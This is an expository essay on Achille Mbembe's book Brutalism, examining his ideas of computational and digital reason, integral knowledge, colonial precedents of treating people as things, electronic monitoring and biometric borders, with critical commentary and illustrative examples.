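# Achille Mbembe on computational reason in "Brutalisme"

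## The book and the meaning of brutalism

*Brutalisme* is a work of political philosophy by Achille Mbembe, a historian and political theorist from Cameroon. It appeared in Paris in early 2020 and in English, as *Brutalism*, in January 2024. The book describes a form of power that treats everything, including people, as raw material to break up, calculate and reshape. Mbembe names this power after a style of architecture and sees digital technology as its technical basis. In his account, enslaved and colonised Africans were the first to experience it, which is why he speaks of a "becoming-Black of the world". He proposes a politics of repair in response.

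Mbembe was born near Otélé, in central Cameroon, in 1957. He studied in Yaoundé and Paris and ran a social science research council in Dakar from 1996 to 2000. He then moved to the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, where he is a research professor. Kevin Okoth, who recounts Mbembe's life in the London Review of Books, credits *De la postcolonie* (2000), a study of power in African states after independence, with changing the direction of postcolonial studies. Mbembe's later books include *Critique of Black Reason*, on race as a modern system of knowledge, and *Necropolitics*, on power that works by exposing whole populations to death.

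In 2024 Mbembe received the Holberg Prize, which the University of Bergen presents each year to a scholar in the humanities, social science, law or theology. The prize honours his work as a whole. The Johannesburg Review of Books, which printed the opening of chapter 3 under the title *‘Like knowledge, ignorance is a form of power’*, wrongly reported that the book itself had won.

### Editions and plan

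La Découverte published the 246-page French original a few weeks before Covid-19 reached Western Europe. Núria Petit's Spanish translation, *Brutalismo*, followed in 2022, and Duke University Press published Steven Corcoran's English translation, *Brutalism*, in 2024. Wits University Press issued the English translation in South Africa, according to Brittle Paper's *Cameroonian Scholar Achille Mbembe's English Translation of Brutalism Forthcoming in 2024* (2023). Martins (2024), in a review for a Brazilian history journal also titled *Brutalismo*, places the book between *Politiques de l'inimitié* (the French original of *Necropolitics*) and *La communauté terrestre*, and reports that Mbembe regards the three as a trilogy.

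The book has a preface, an introduction, eight chapters and a short conclusion. Most of its argument about computation is in chapters 1 and 3, and chapters 2, 5 and 8 add to it.

| Chapter | Pages (Duke) | Main matter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Universal Domination | 9–26 | Technology, the manufactured human being, brutalism as an age and as a use of force |
| 2. Fracturing | 27–39 | The seizure of land, digitisation, borders that follow people around |
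| 3. Animism and Viscerality | 40–57 | Digital reason as a way of knowing; African ideas of the person |
| 4. Virilism | 58–77 | Sexual domination in the colony and after |
| 5. Border-Bodies | 78–90 | Counting, sorting and watching "surplus" populations |
| 6. Circulations | 91–104 | Who may move across the planet and who may not |
| 7. The Community of Captives | 105–124 | Cameroon, thinly veiled; hope and flight |
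| 8. Potential Humanity and the Politics of the Living | 125–146 | African objects in European museums, and another relation between people and things |

### What Mbembe takes from architecture

The French word *brut* means raw, and from the 1950s on, brutalist architects left their concrete bare. *Achille Mbembe, Brutalisme* (Tranchant, 2020), a review in a Quebec philosophy journal, describes the style as combining exposed concrete, simple elements repeated many times, gigantic scale and some utopianism. It mentions Le Corbusier's Cité radieuse as a sometimes-cited example and says Boston City Hall seems to crush the imagination under tonnes of concrete.

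Mbembe says in his first line that he borrows the term "brutalism" from architecture. He mostly borrows an operation, in which a builder takes raw material out of the ground, breaks it down, and forces it into a shape that he expects to last. In *Africa*, a 2020 interview for the French online journal Mediapart, the journalist Joseph Confavreux asked him how the metaphor helps. Mbembe replied that brutalism in architecture is a way of distributing force and applying it to materials, and he called it a planned destruction whose purpose is "to build the indestructible". Outside architecture, the material is bodies instead of concrete. Mbembe can extend the term this way because he already thinks of politics as work on material. In a phrase that Okoth quotes, architecture and politics both "concern the orderly arranging of materials and bodies".

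Mbembe borrows the architectural term selectively, keeping its sense of weight and force but little of the movement's social ambition. A reviewer for the Norwegian paper Ny Tid points out that Reyner Banham, the critic who popularised the word, understood brutalism as an ethic more than an aesthetic. Many of the buildings were public housing or town halls. Mbembe's argument does not depend on being fair to the architects, but the image can mislead readers. In *Achille Mbembe, Brutalism*, written for an architecture journal, Bertocci describes a "brutalist project" opposed to the nationalism of blood and soil, as though Mbembe were recommending brutalism, a reading that is hard to reconcile with anything Mbembe told Confavreux.

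### A definition with calculation in it

In the same answer to Confavreux, Mbembe gives his most compact definition of brutalism, as a programme of "reducing all that exists to the category of objects and matter" and placing it within "the sphere of calculation". A person, a river or a feeling first loses whatever standing would have exempted it from being treated as a thing. Someone can then measure, compare and forecast its quantities. Mbembe adds that this is "integral functionalism, a way of organising the recourse to force". Calculation is presumably linked to force because whoever has measured a body or a population knows where to use force on it.

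Mbembe also uses the word in other ways. In chapter 1 it describes an age, that of "fabricable being in a fabricated world" (own translation from the Spanish). A few pages later it means a way of administering force, and then the transfer of battlefield techniques to civilian life, as when police fire rubber bullets and grenades at unarmed demonstrators. In the introduction, brutalism is the high point of "a form of power without external limits or an outside" (quoted in Majumder, 2024, *Achille Mbembe. Brutalism*). In a passage from the French text that appears in the magazine Terremoto, power acts as a "geomorphic force", one that shapes land. Martins finds another meaning, a social war waged across the planet against workers. He complains that Mbembe's concepts are vague and do not start from a delimited empirical object, though he grants that the vagueness leaves room for new readings.

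The complaint seems right. An age, a kind of power and a programme are different sorts of thing, and it is not obvious what a police grenade has to do with computation. Mbembe comes closest to connecting these in a radio interview with Bourmeau (2020), where he says he wanted a name for a tight convergence of political reason, the logic of the new technology, and violence against bodies, brains and nature. Still, the definition he gave Confavreux is the most useful for anyone interested in computation, because it makes calculation part of what brutalism is.

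### Instrumental reason and its two partners

Instrumental reason is reasoning about means. A company that wants as much timber as it can get from a forest at the lowest cost can use instrumental reason to decide where to put the roads and how many saws to buy, but not whether the forest ought to come down. Nobody could live without this sort of thinking. In the 1940s, Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno made famous the worry that people come to mistake it for the whole of reason, so that any question about ends starts to sound like a matter of taste.

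Mbembe shares the worry about instrumental reason, but he told Confavreux that the critique of reason must be kept apart from "a war against reason". He also thinks the relationship between means and ends "has been turned inside out", and in chapter 1 he writes that technology is no longer simply a means, nor even an end. If that is so, the term "instrumental reason" depends on a distinction that no longer holds, yet he keeps using it. Perhaps the most charitable reading is that efficiency, once the measure of a means, has itself become the goal. This fits chapter 3, where Mbembe calls "optimal performance and efficiency" a key demand of the time.

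On page 23 of the French edition, Mbembe presents instrumental reason as one part of a larger compound. He writes that "universal domination" rests on the close interlocking of several figures of reason, and he names three pairs, which Tranchant quotes: economic and instrumental reason, electronic and digital reason, and neurological and biological reason. A "figure" here is best understood as a form that reasoning takes in a given period. Mbembe does not define the pairs in this sentence, so their content has to come from elsewhere in the book and from the interviews.

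Economic and instrumental reason means valuing things by what they yield. Seen this way, a person looks like "a simple economic agent that one can use as one pleases", as Mbembe told Confavreux, and capital extends past the sea floor to atoms, cells and neurons. One of his cases in chapter 1 is the sale of blood plasma to the pharmaceutical industry by people whose only source of income is their bodies.

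Electronic and digital reason covers collecting, storing and processing data, and making predictions from it. Tranchant takes digitisation to be the technical foundation of the whole structure, and quotes Mbembe's phrase for it, the "transcendental jaw" that now draws the map of the world (own translation from the French). "Transcendental" is Kant's word for whatever sets the conditions under which anything can appear to us. On this reading, digital systems not only describe the world but also determine in advance what can appear in it. Mbembe's plainest example is the border. In a passage that Martins quotes, he argues that drones, infrared sensors, biometric checks and chip cards full of personal data turn the border from a line on the ground into something mobile, portable and present everywhere.

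The third pair, neurological and biological reason, treats the living body and the brain as matter that technology can read and rewrite. Mbembe warned Confavreux of "a biosynthetic humanity susceptible to encoding". *A Dream of Another World*, Ekotto's chapter-by-chapter review of the book, describes an example from chapter 4, a future sexuality that stimulates the brain's pleasure zones directly, without physical contact.

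Bookkeeping, statistics and physiology are all much older than the computer, so the claim depends mainly on how the three figures interlock. A phone illustrates this, though the breakdown here is not Mbembe's. The phone logs what holds its owner's attention, and a firm sells a forecast of what will hold it next, which is a forecast of a state of the owner's nervous system. It would be artificial to say which of the three figures is at work at any one moment. Mbembe probably does not mean the list to be complete. It leaves out the state, but when he lists for Bourmeau the logics that now target bodies, he puts the political one first, ahead of the economic and the technological.

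### The computational turn

Mbembe calls the historical change behind all this the "computational turn". In the version of the interview on the website New Frame, Confavreux says Mbembe defines it by two changes: material production becomes digital production, and the economy turns into neurobiology. Another English version is worded slightly differently, and in it Confavreux says Mbembe also speaks of "new forms of exhaustion" that result from the second change.

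The first half of the definition is false if taken literally, because factories and mines have not turned into software. Mbembe knows this, since extraction from the ground is one of his constant themes, and he says in the same interview that matter, bodies and nerves remain the main targets of the new forms of domination. He seems to mean that material production is now subject to digital measurement and control. Elsewhere in the interview he says, more carefully, that human societies and living things are "being reconfigured by the yardstick of digital technology".

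The second half is more obscure, and Mbembe does not explain it. He appears to mean that economic activity once needed people mainly as workers and buyers, and now acts directly on their attention, desire and mood. He speaks to Confavreux of people "whose desires and expectations can be anticipated". When Bourmeau suggests that algorithms managing attention are an example of the technological logic at work on bodies, Mbembe agrees at once.

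In Corcoran's translation, Mbembe calls the way of knowing that belongs to this turn "digital reason", and also the "digital and algorithmic ratio" (*ratio* is Latin for reason). "Computational reason" is a plainer label for this way of knowing, which works by collecting data, calculating and predicting. It is narrower than brutalism, which is a form of power and includes much violence that no computer directs. Mbembe ties computational reason to an old dream of integral knowledge, or knowledge that leaves nothing out.

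### Arguing through an image

Mbembe builds the book on what he calls an *image-pensée*, or thought-image, rather than on a thesis supported by data. He describes it as a background from which "a myriad of situations, stories and actors" stand out (French edition, p. 11, cited in Tranchant; own translation). Anders Dunker, a reviewer quoted on Duke's page for *Brutalism*, borrows another phrase from Mbembe's introduction, "panoramic fresco".

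A passage in chapter 1 illustrates this. A teenager from a poor, racialised neighbourhood steals a can of beer and is arrested, tried, fined and put on probation. To stay out of prison, the teenager has to rent an electronic bracelet, with both monthly and daily charges. The town collects the fine, and a private company collects the rest. Within about a page, Mbembe moves from this case to neoliberalism as a whole, which he describes, from the position of racialised bodies, as a vast apparatus for pumping and burning. He connects the two through the image of extraction, without saying how many teenagers wear such bracelets or what the companies earn.

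The book has scholarly notes. The opening of chapter 3 alone, as the Johannesburg Review of Books printed it, has nineteen, many of them citing recent research on algorithms and big data. But Mbembe mostly uses the notes to refer readers to other work, and he seldom weighs one finding against another.

Tranchant acknowledges the obvious objection that a writer who starts from an image of crushing will find crushing everywhere, a form of confirmation bias. He replies that Mbembe aims less to describe than to make something visible, and that the charge would hold only if one ignored this imaginative purpose. Okoth is more critical. He admires Mbembe as a synthesiser, but finds so many ideas and references in this book that a coherent vision is hard to make out. Tranchant's defence is reasonable for the image itself, which a reader may or may not find illuminating, but it is weaker for the unqualified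 generalisations that accompany the image. When Mbembe tells Confavreux that "there is no longer anything human that does not have a digital double", he is making a factual claim about everyone alive, which an image cannot show to be true.

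## What counts as knowledge under computational reason

At the start of chapter 3 of *Brutalism*, Mbembe writes that people have never had so much information about almost everything, yet ignorance and indifference have never been so widespread. He sees no contradiction in this because ignorance is also a form of power, allowing people to escape almost all responsibility for what they do not know. His notes cite research on migration offices. A hypothetical example is a ministry that never counts the people who drown on the way to its coast, and so has no figure to answer for.

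If information and ignorance can grow together, then having information is not the same as understanding. Mbembe spends the next few pages explaining what having information is instead. His argument is compressed, and he interrupts it with a long quotation from Friedrich Georg Jünger about volcanic machinery, but it follows an order.

### From numbers to the end of mystery

Mbembe begins by saying that critics have worn out the idea of progress, but that the wish behind it, to master nature and life completely, is as strong as ever and now comes down to "quantifying and draining the world". Numbers take precedence over words and become "the ultimate guarantor rather than simple indicators of reality". He gives no example, but a thermometer can illustrate the difference. If a patient is shivering and the thermometer reads normal, a doctor would normally treat the reading as an indicator and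 might suspect the thermometer, but a doctor who took the reading as the guarantor of reality would doubt the patient instead.

Digital reason, Mbembe writes, "views the world as an immense reservoir from which to draw". In this view, knowing something has a point only if it permits "draining, drilling, and extracting", and only if someone can turn what is extracted into something else and offer it for consumption. Mbembe applies this mining vocabulary directly to data, which he calls a raw material. For example, one phone's location history is worth little by itself, but a company that combines it with a million others can sell a forecast of which streets will be busy on Saturday.

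Mbembe describes machines that collect data on a huge scale, analyse it immediately or later, pick out significant correlations and interpret them automatically. A correlation means only that two things tend to vary together. If customers who stop opening a company's emails often cancel soon afterwards, the software can label such a customer "likely to leave" without anyone asking why people leave.

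Mbembe writes that this regime of knowledge, "were it to exist", would cover "the totality of current and imaginable phenomena", including intentions, habits, desires and "people's most hidden aspirations". The conditional suggests that here, at least, he is describing an ambition. He was less careful when he told Confavreux that everything human already has a digital double.

Mbembe also says that knowledge for its own sake now counts as worthless, and that monetizable value is "the only criterion of the truth of knowledge". This combines two claims. The first, that people pay only for knowledge they can use or sell, exaggerates something familiar. The second, that saleability decides what is true, is much stranger. A firm that sells forecasts of who will repay a loan has to be right fairly often or it will lose its customers, so its income depends on truth in the ordinary sense. Perhaps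 he means that nobody bothers to establish truths that nobody can sell, so in practice they do not count. That would be a more plausible claim, about which questions people ask.

The final ambition is to "strip the real forever of its fundamental shadow", so that no mystery remains and human beings are fully transparent to themselves. Mbembe asks whether this is possible and does not answer directly, though he clearly doubts it. He writes that the more science pushes back ignorance, the more prejudice and credulity spread, as though humanity needed "a dark and obscure background". He offers no measurement of credulity, past or present, but the remark connects the chapter's opening puzzle to the rest by showing that he does not expect people to become more reasonable as they get more data.

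### The theory inside the algorithm

Some enthusiasts for big data have thought that enough of it would make theories unnecessary. Mbembe quotes the philosopher Pierre Lévy, who calls this an "epistemological illusion", and then comments, "A false trial, perhaps." The phrase probably renders *faux procès*, French for an unfair accusation. The accusation would be unfair because nobody can do without theory, even if they try. Mbembe says that behind each statistic, piece of data and algorithm there is a hypothesis, "a theory that does not say its name". Lévy would presumably agree, so the two differ less than the comment suggests.

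In an invented example, a bank receives 1,000 loan applications from each of two districts. The risk is the same in both, since 50 applicants (5%) from each would fail to repay if everyone got a loan. The bank's officers nevertheless refused 400 applicants from the first district and 100 from the second, for reasons unrelated to risk. The bank now trains software on those decisions to predict how likely a new applicant is to be refused. For people who differ only in their address, the prediction is 40% in the first district and 10% in the second. This fourfold difference correctly describes what the officers did, but the bank makes an error if it reads it as a difference in risk. That reading relies on the unstated theory that past refusals measure risk, which the bank has not tested by calculating these figures.

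Suppose the bank had trained the software on repayments instead. With 30 defaults on 600 loans in the first district and 45 on 900 in the second, the default rate is 5% in both, so the gap disappears. But this calculation also relies on a theory, that the people who got loans resemble the people who did not. The example stipulates this, whereas a real bank would have to find out whether it is true. Mbembe's "each" therefore holds up rather well, because a bank can change its theory or state it, but cannot run the calculation without one.

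Mbembe also makes a stronger claim, that the hidden idea is "capable of generating the reality that it claims to describe". This can happen at the bank. If the bank follows the software the next year, with another 1,000 applicants from each district, it will have 800 refusals on file from one district and 200 from the other, and the old ratio will look confirmed when it retrains the software. If some of the refused applicants then borrow from more expensive lenders and cannot keep up with the payments, even the repayment figures may start to fit the software's predictions. The claim is true only where people act on a prediction in a way that changes the data they later collect. A forecast of rain does not make it rain, for example, but Mbembe writes as though the claim were always true.

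### How much of this is new?

Mbembe calls integral knowledge "an old fantasy" and says digital reason has given it "a new lease on life". He does not date the fantasy, but a famous version comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in the universe at one moment and could calculate the whole past and future from them.

The reasoning is not new either. Mbembe says that the older technical reason and the digital kind both combine causal thinking, teleological thinking (thinking about purposes) and prediction. An engineer who builds a steam pump knows that heat makes steam expand, wants to drain a mine, and works out how much coal that will take. The designer of a video recommender looks for what keeps people watching, wants them to watch longer, and predicts which clip will do it. Mbembe adds that under both kinds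 of reason, knowledge "gets reduced to an apparatus", an organisation that constrains people.

Computational reason may still be new in its unlimited scope. The ambition to know everything is old, and Laplace's intellect would have known people's desires along with everything else, but the practical reach has changed. In the 1830s the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet noticed that the number of crimes in France hardly varied from year to year. He could forecast the total, but not who would commit them. A company with a phone's records tries to forecast what its owner will do, and can do this cheaply for millions of people.

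Automation is a better candidate. A customer whom a loan officer turns down can ask for a reason, and the officer can reconsider. When software both finds the correlation and interprets it, either no one looks at the figure and decides what it means, or that decision happened earlier, when someone chose the training data. Steam pumps did nothing like this. Mbembe says that machines "increasingly" carry out this work, and that qualifier is about right.

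He also says they do so "with the ultimate ambition to displace sites of sovereignty". A machine that sorts data has no such ambition, so it must belong to the people who own or commission it. In a note he refers to the geographer Louise Amoore, who writes on cloud computing, but he does not explain the claim. Presumably he means that binding decisions move from courts and ministries to whoever runs the systems. If the loan software screened travellers instead, the person who set its threshold would in effect decide who enters the country. Governments handed decisions to experts and contractors long before they had computers, so the displacement is new mainly where automation makes it hard to find anyone who decided, which makes it more a consequence of automation than a separate novelty.

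Tranchant (2024), in *Faire de l'histoire de la philosophie avec Achille Mbembe*, links Mbembe to Georg Lukács, Horkheimer and Adorno, who held that capitalism brings its own definition of reason and treats it as universal. For Tranchant, Mbembe's contribution is to describe this reason as brutality and to make the slave trade and the colony part of its foundation. Tranchant says that the link with Marxism is his own and that Mbembe has never claimed it. If Tranchant is right, a reader could doubt that computational reason is a new form of reason and still accept much of the book.

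### Algorithms in place of reason

Mbembe had been bolder in an interview with the Norwegian journalist Torbjørn Tumyr Nilsen in Bergen in November 2018. He substantially revised the transcript before it appeared in English as Nilsen's *Thoughts on the planetary* (2019). There he says that the algorithm has replaced the machine as the mark of the age, and that reason is giving way to instrumental rationality or is simply being reduced to "procedural or algorithmic processing of information". He says he is frightened by the confusion of knowledge with data and by the belief that "that which is not computable does not exist".

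Mbembe uses "reason" to mean a faculty that human beings share and that lets them ask about ends. The reformed version he hopes for "marries thinking, feeling and projecting". When he says that algorithms are replacing reason, he could mean that people are losing the faculty or that institutions have stopped using it. The loan officers in the invented bank can still think as well as before, but the bank no longer asks them to. The second reading requires much less evidence and is enough for his political point.

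In the interview, Mbembe also raises a worry that seems to conflict with chapter 3. The threat in the book is a kind of knowledge that nothing escapes, but he tells Nilsen that "many bodies already fall beyond the scope of calculation", meaning people such as the unemployed in South Africa, whose work the economy has no use for. Fears of being counted and of being left out both make sense if only the computable matters. He therefore asks who will draw the line between the calculable and the incalculable. He leaves open whether people might turn the new instruments of calculation into instruments of liberation.

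Mbembe also does not want to give up on reason. He told Nilsen that dismissing it wholesale would deeply damage "the category of truth itself". This helps explain the odd sentence about money in chapter 3, where he is reporting that others, as he sees it, now treat saleability as the test of truth. He cannot believe this himself, or he would have no basis for complaining about it.

### Selective evidence and machine-made proofs

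When Tranchant defended the book's imaginative method against the charge of confirmation bias, he quoted William Blake's line that what is now proved was once only imagined. Blake's line is about things that somebody did go on to prove, so it supports imagining first but doesn't excuse a writer from proving the claim afterward. This matters for chapter 3, which has many sentences with "only", "alone" and "each" that a single counterexample can refute.

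Public weather services are a counterexample. They collect enormous amounts of data, process them automatically, make predictions, and give much of the result away. Epidemiologists are another, since they count deaths in order to prevent them. Mbembe could reply that forecasts and healthy workers have economic value too, but then "monetizable" would cover everything useful and the claim would have little content. His point about hidden theories also applies to him, because someone who starts from an image of draining and crushing has already decided what will count as an example. He does at least announce his image on the first page, whereas the bank does not announce its theory.

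Pure mathematics is a harder case for him. AI systems now write proofs in languages such as Lean, which let a program check every step. These systems learned from masses of data, and the companies that build them no doubt hope to profit. But each step of such a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and the theorem would be just as true if nobody could profit from it. So neither correlation nor saleable value, the two parts of chapter 3's description, is what makes the theorem knowledge. Mbembe's best reply is in the 2018 interview, where he told Nilsen that he was not against mathematics but that "it can't be enough to do correct mathematics", since we still have to determine what it implies "for the life of beings". That is reasonable to say of any theorem, whether a person or an AI proves it, but it gives up the claim about what now counts as true in favor of one about what truths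 are for. He went on to say that correct mathematics alone, pushed far enough, "destroys theory". That is hard to reconcile with the fact that many of the best proofs connect one part of mathematics to another.

### Machine-made language

In October 2026, Mbembe published *La langue française à l'ère de l'automatisation intégrale* in the journal Le Grand Continent. According to the summary at the head of the essay, it has never been easier to produce and translate text in a language that is not one's own, but this multilingualism, which large companies increasingly shape, impoverishes our relation to the world.

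Much of Mbembe's essay *The French Language in the Era of Total Automation* (English translation by Carolyn Shread, 2026) is history. In 1539 François I ordered that legal documents be written in French, and, according to Mbembe, in a French so clear that nobody would need to interpret them. This ideal of a perfectly clear language is at least related to integral knowledge, though Mbembe does not make the comparison. Sailors, traders, teachers and missionaries took French to other continents, and in Africa it also spread through conquest. Mbembe argues that Africans did more than adapt to French. They "conquered" it, and it became a language belonging to Africa, which changed as it mixed with local languages and enriched them in turn.

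Mbembe writes that Big Tech is driving a project for "the total automation of existence" and wants to replace social organisations and institutions with connected objects, services and apps. Google Translate and DeepL are free to anyone. ChatGPT acts as a personal tutor, corrects a learner's mistakes and suggests what to write about. In his view, these AI tools affect both how people learn a language and the language itself.

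Some of this extends the book, since the essay names who has the ambition to displace sovereignty, which chapter 3 left unclear. But the account of language has changed. In *Brutalism* numbers displace words, and Mbembe was still writing along those lines in 2023 in *La communauté terrestre*. *Algorithms, Necropolitics, and the Ethics of the Passerby* (Ilea, 2025) reports that in the 2023 book technology replaces the word with gesture and artificial organs, and the great event of the age is probably "the exhaustion of the history of the word". That description does not fit chatbots, which calculate words and add to their number. The closest passage in *Brutalism* is in chapter 3, where Mbembe suggests that what is new, "perhaps", is the accelerated production of "symbols without any real". He did not have chatbots in mind, but the phrase suits them better than anything he says there about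 extraction.

The hidden theory also matters for Mbembe's hopes about African French. A tutoring program trained mostly on text from France, for example, might mark an ordinary expression from Abidjan as a mistake, on the unstated theory that what is frequent in its data is correct. Still, the history Mbembe recounts gives some reason for optimism, because Africans have already taken over one language that was imposed by force and used it in ways its owners never intended.

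## The calculated human and the colonial precedents

Mbembe opens Chapter 1 of *Brutalisme* by describing a gigantic race, in which human beings have spent four centuries building tools and machines and turning matter into energy in pursuit of supremacy over the universe. He writes that Western philosophy set language against this kind of force and long held that speech is what makes human beings human. Speech allowed people to reason and also to refrain from something they could do, a restraint that technology lacked.

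Philosophers therefore divided the world into a realm of signs, meaning and value and a lower realm of tools and machines. Tools served meaning, as a printing press serves what people want to say. Mbembe adds that technology was also supposed to remove whatever separated human beings from their own essence, and so end alienation, and with it history. He thinks it has failed at this.

Mbembe also thinks the division has lapsed, because people now think, symbolise and remember through their devices. But people were already recording memories on clay tablets five thousand years ago, so the division between people and tools was never complete. A belief about the ranking may have lapsed instead, and Mbembe himself doubts that the ranking ever held everywhere.

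In its place, he says, capitalism and technoscience are building a world that can have an "outside" only if that outside is "calculable and, consequently, appropriable" (own translation from the Spanish). But being calculable is not enough to make something appropriable. Astronomers know the distance to the Moon to within centimetres, and nobody owns it. A surveyor's map lets a company trade plots in a valley, but the company gets the valley only if a law or an army takes it from the people who live there. Most of Mbembe's cases involve taking, so the question in each is how much calculation contributes to the taking.

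### The fabricable human

In such a world, human beings also become products of what Mbembe calls "calculating fabrication". He gives few examples. A clear one is the work of the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced in 2018 that he had edited the genomes of twin girls as embryos. Mbembe described a looser idea to Confavreux, that of a person whose behaviour others can fix and whose "fundamental traits" they can sculpt. Shaping a habit, as an app does when it gets its user to look at it forty times a day, is far less than designing a person, and prediction is weaker still because it need not change anyone.

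In Chapter 1, Mbembe treats these as one, but he hedges. After writing that technology and the truth of being now share one dwelling, he adds, "At least, this is the new belief" (own translation). His account of the fabricable human is therefore partly a report of what people think about themselves. In *Metamorphic Humanity*, a review of Mbembe's earlier book *Critique of Black Reason*, Olla objects to a similar passage. She writes that human beings have always depended on the inanimate world and changed with it, so this flux is no cause for alarm. She would rather ask which forms of power dehumanise which people.

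Mbembe has a political reason for alarm. He told Confavreux that most of the great struggles for emancipation relied on a sharp separation between persons and things. An abolitionist argues that the slaveholder has wrongly classed a person as a thing. That argument loses a premise if everyone comes to believe that persons and things belong to a single category. This is probably the best argument in this part of the book, although Mbembe weakens it by also wanting to soften the boundary, drawing on African ideas about animate objects.

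A digital double is the set of records that stands in for someone when others make a decision about them. Suppose a tenant's file lists an eviction that belongs to somebody else with the same name. A landlord who reads only the file will turn the tenant away, whatever the tenant says. Mbembe writes in chapter 1 that the physical person need not coincide with the digital one, and that the passage between them is what counts. He has in mind people who like having several selves, not people like the tenant, who want the two to match.

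The anthropologist Victoria Bernal, who studies how Eritreans abroad use the internet, gives a reason to doubt that everyone has such a double. In *Digitality and Decolonization* (2021), she points out that digital records have not yet fully captured the lives of people with little internet access, in Africa and elsewhere. She thinks this may turn out to be an advantage for them.

### Handing over judgement

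Mbembe believes that liberal democracy is in danger partly because more and more people no longer want to think and judge for themselves. He says many prefer, "as yesterday", to delegate this to other authorities, and now even to machines. The "yesterday" is fair, since Kant was already complaining in 1784 about people who relied on a book for their understanding and a pastor for their conscience. But Mbembe offers no evidence that the number of such people is growing.

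Mbembe's worry follows from his view that politics starts when one person speaks and another answers. Software's effect on that exchange depends a good deal on what people delegate to it. A voter who lets software choose a candidate has dropped out of the exchange, while one who asks it for the best arguments against a favourite candidate may return better prepared.

Mbembe writes about people who give up judgement over their own lives. A border officer who relies on a risk score is instead delegating a judgement about a traveller, who never agreed to it. Chapter 1 does not distinguish between these cases, but only the second resembles anything that happened in a colony.

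### From the slave trade to everyone

The phrase "becoming-Black of the world" comes from *Critique of Black Reason* (2013). In that book, as Olla explains, the Atlantic slave trade turned Africans into "human-merchandise, human-metal, and human-money". Enslaved people still spoke, remembered and ran away, so they lived as both persons and things. Mbembe sees the "human-thing, human-machine, human-code" of the present as a successor to this condition. People now have to market themselves like merchandise, and capital can do without many of them. In a passage of *Brutalisme* that Tranchant quotes, he says that the *condition nègre* is becoming universal for a large part of humanity. *Nègre* is both a word for a Black person and an old racial insult, and the English "Black" does not convey the insult.

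Historians have found a good deal of calculation in slavery. Caitlin Rosenthal's *Accounting for Slavery* (2018) describes planters in the American South who used printed account books to record how much cotton each enslaved person picked in a day and each person's value at the start and end of the year. This supports Mbembe, since slave owners were measuring, comparing and pricing people long before computers. But the account books only recorded ownership, which rested on the law and the violence behind it.

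The book's most quotable line on the subject is "coloniser, c'est brutaliser" ("to colonise is to brutalise"; French edition, p. 108). The line comes from the chapter on sexual domination and does not mention calculation. Tranchant explains that Mbembe sees the colony as the place where rulers first demolished and remade bodies on a huge scale, along with people's experience of their own bodies and desires.

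Mbembe writes in chapter 1 that slavery and colonial rule were economic systems and also enormous machines for manufacturing racial and cultural difference. In the 1930s, for example, Belgian officials in Rwanda issued identity cards that listed each holder as Hutu, Tutsi or Twa, which hardened categories that had been more fluid. This is close to the claim in chapter 3 that a hidden theory can generate the reality it is supposed to describe.

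Mbembe also calls Africa "the laboratory" of planetary changes (p. 13, own translation). This could mean that Europeans tried out methods on Africans and then used them elsewhere, or that Africans are working out ways of living that others will need. He seems to intend both. The second reading is more hopeful, and according to the headline of a SenePlus interview, the figures of the world to come are taking shape in Africa. He told Confavreux that much of what the continent contains "still escapes calculation and appropriation". If so, there is still a very large incalculable outside, and the world described in chapter 1 must be an unfinished project.

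### What Mbembe changes in Césaire and Arendt

The idea that colonial methods return to the colonising countries predates Mbembe's work. In *Discourse on Colonialism* (1950), the Martinican poet and politician Aimé Césaire argued that Nazism did to Europeans what they had long accepted being done to colonised peoples. Hannah Arendt's *The Origins of Totalitarianism* followed a year later, and Okoth notes that both writers used the image of a boomerang.

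Césaire and Arendt were explaining a particular catastrophe in Europe, whereas Mbembe makes a much broader claim about a condition that could reach anyone, anywhere. Tranchant writes that Mbembe extends Arendt's analysis to the whole history of the West, with colonial reason as one of its constitutive parts. A historian examining the boomerang argument can ask which officer or manual carried a method from one place to another, but this is harder to ask of a condition that is becoming universal.

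Mbembe does not fully accept the older argument either. When Confavreux asked about parallels with the past, Mbembe listed three accounts of European violence, including the one in which Europeans turned their violence outward to the colonies, and said he did not intend to repeat any of them. He wanted to grasp "an unprecedented moment". It is hard to see how the moment can be unprecedented if enslaved Africans have already lived through it. Perhaps the treatment of people as things is old and only the technical means and the reach are new, which would make the two claims consistent.

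### The can of beer again

Mbembe's most detailed example of extraction from a body is a teenager who steals a can of beer and has to rent an electronic bracelet. He introduces the case with a theory of "moral poverty", which he takes from the American writer Jackie Wang. On this theory, a child who grows up among delinquent and jobless adults is already suspect. The political scientist John DiIulio popularised the term in the 1990s, when he predicted a wave of young "superpredators". Youth crime fell instead, but his very crude forecast had helped lead many states to make their laws on young offenders harsher.

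Mbembe does not name a country or a person, but the details closely match the case of Thomas Barrett, which Human Rights Watch described in *Profiting from Probation* (2014). Barrett stole a can of beer in Augusta, Georgia, in 2012, and a court fined him $200 and put him on probation. The bracelet cost about $12 a day, so after seventeen days it had cost more than the fine. He sold his blood plasma to raise money, but fell behind and went to jail. Barrett was a grown man and a former pharmacist. If this is the case Mbembe had in mind, he is mistaken in describing the person as a minor. The mistake hardly affects his point about extraction, but it does affect his use of the story to show what happens to racialised children.

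Computation plays a small part here. The bracelet sends a signal, and software checks it against the terms of the probation and alerts someone to any breach. This allows a company to supervise a person without a cell or a guard, and to charge by the day. A judge imposed a year of this monitoring over a can of beer, the terms of probation required the offender to pay for it, and the threat of jail made the debt collectable. Mbembe mentions "algorithmic devices" once, at the end of a list of things that prisons need.

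The penal system could extract money from bodies without this equipment. After the Civil War, Southern states leased prisoners to mines and plantations. Most of these prisoners were Black, and many had been convicted of petty offences. That history ties the bracelet to slavery more firmly than Mbembe's image of pumping and burning does, but it involves courts and contracts rather than computation. The risk scores that some American judges see when they set bail would have been a better example for his argument about computation.

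### Border-bodies

In an essay for Eurozine that overlaps with chapter 2 of the book, Mbembe gives "computation" three meanings. It is a technical system that captures and processes data, a force that produces subjects and objects in series, and an institution that creates a new common sense. He then observes that borders also capture, identify, sort and classify. "Borderization" is his word for the process by which powerful states make certain spaces permanently impassable for certain classes of people.

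A border-body is a person who carries this sorting around. In his lecture *The Idea of a Borderless World*, Mbembe (2019) spoke of the biometric border extending into the body itself. The European Union's fingerprint database for asylum seekers, Eurodac, shows how this can work. If officials in Greece register a woman's fingerprints and she later applies for asylum in Germany, a computer can find the Greek record almost at once, even if she has lost her papers or changed her name.

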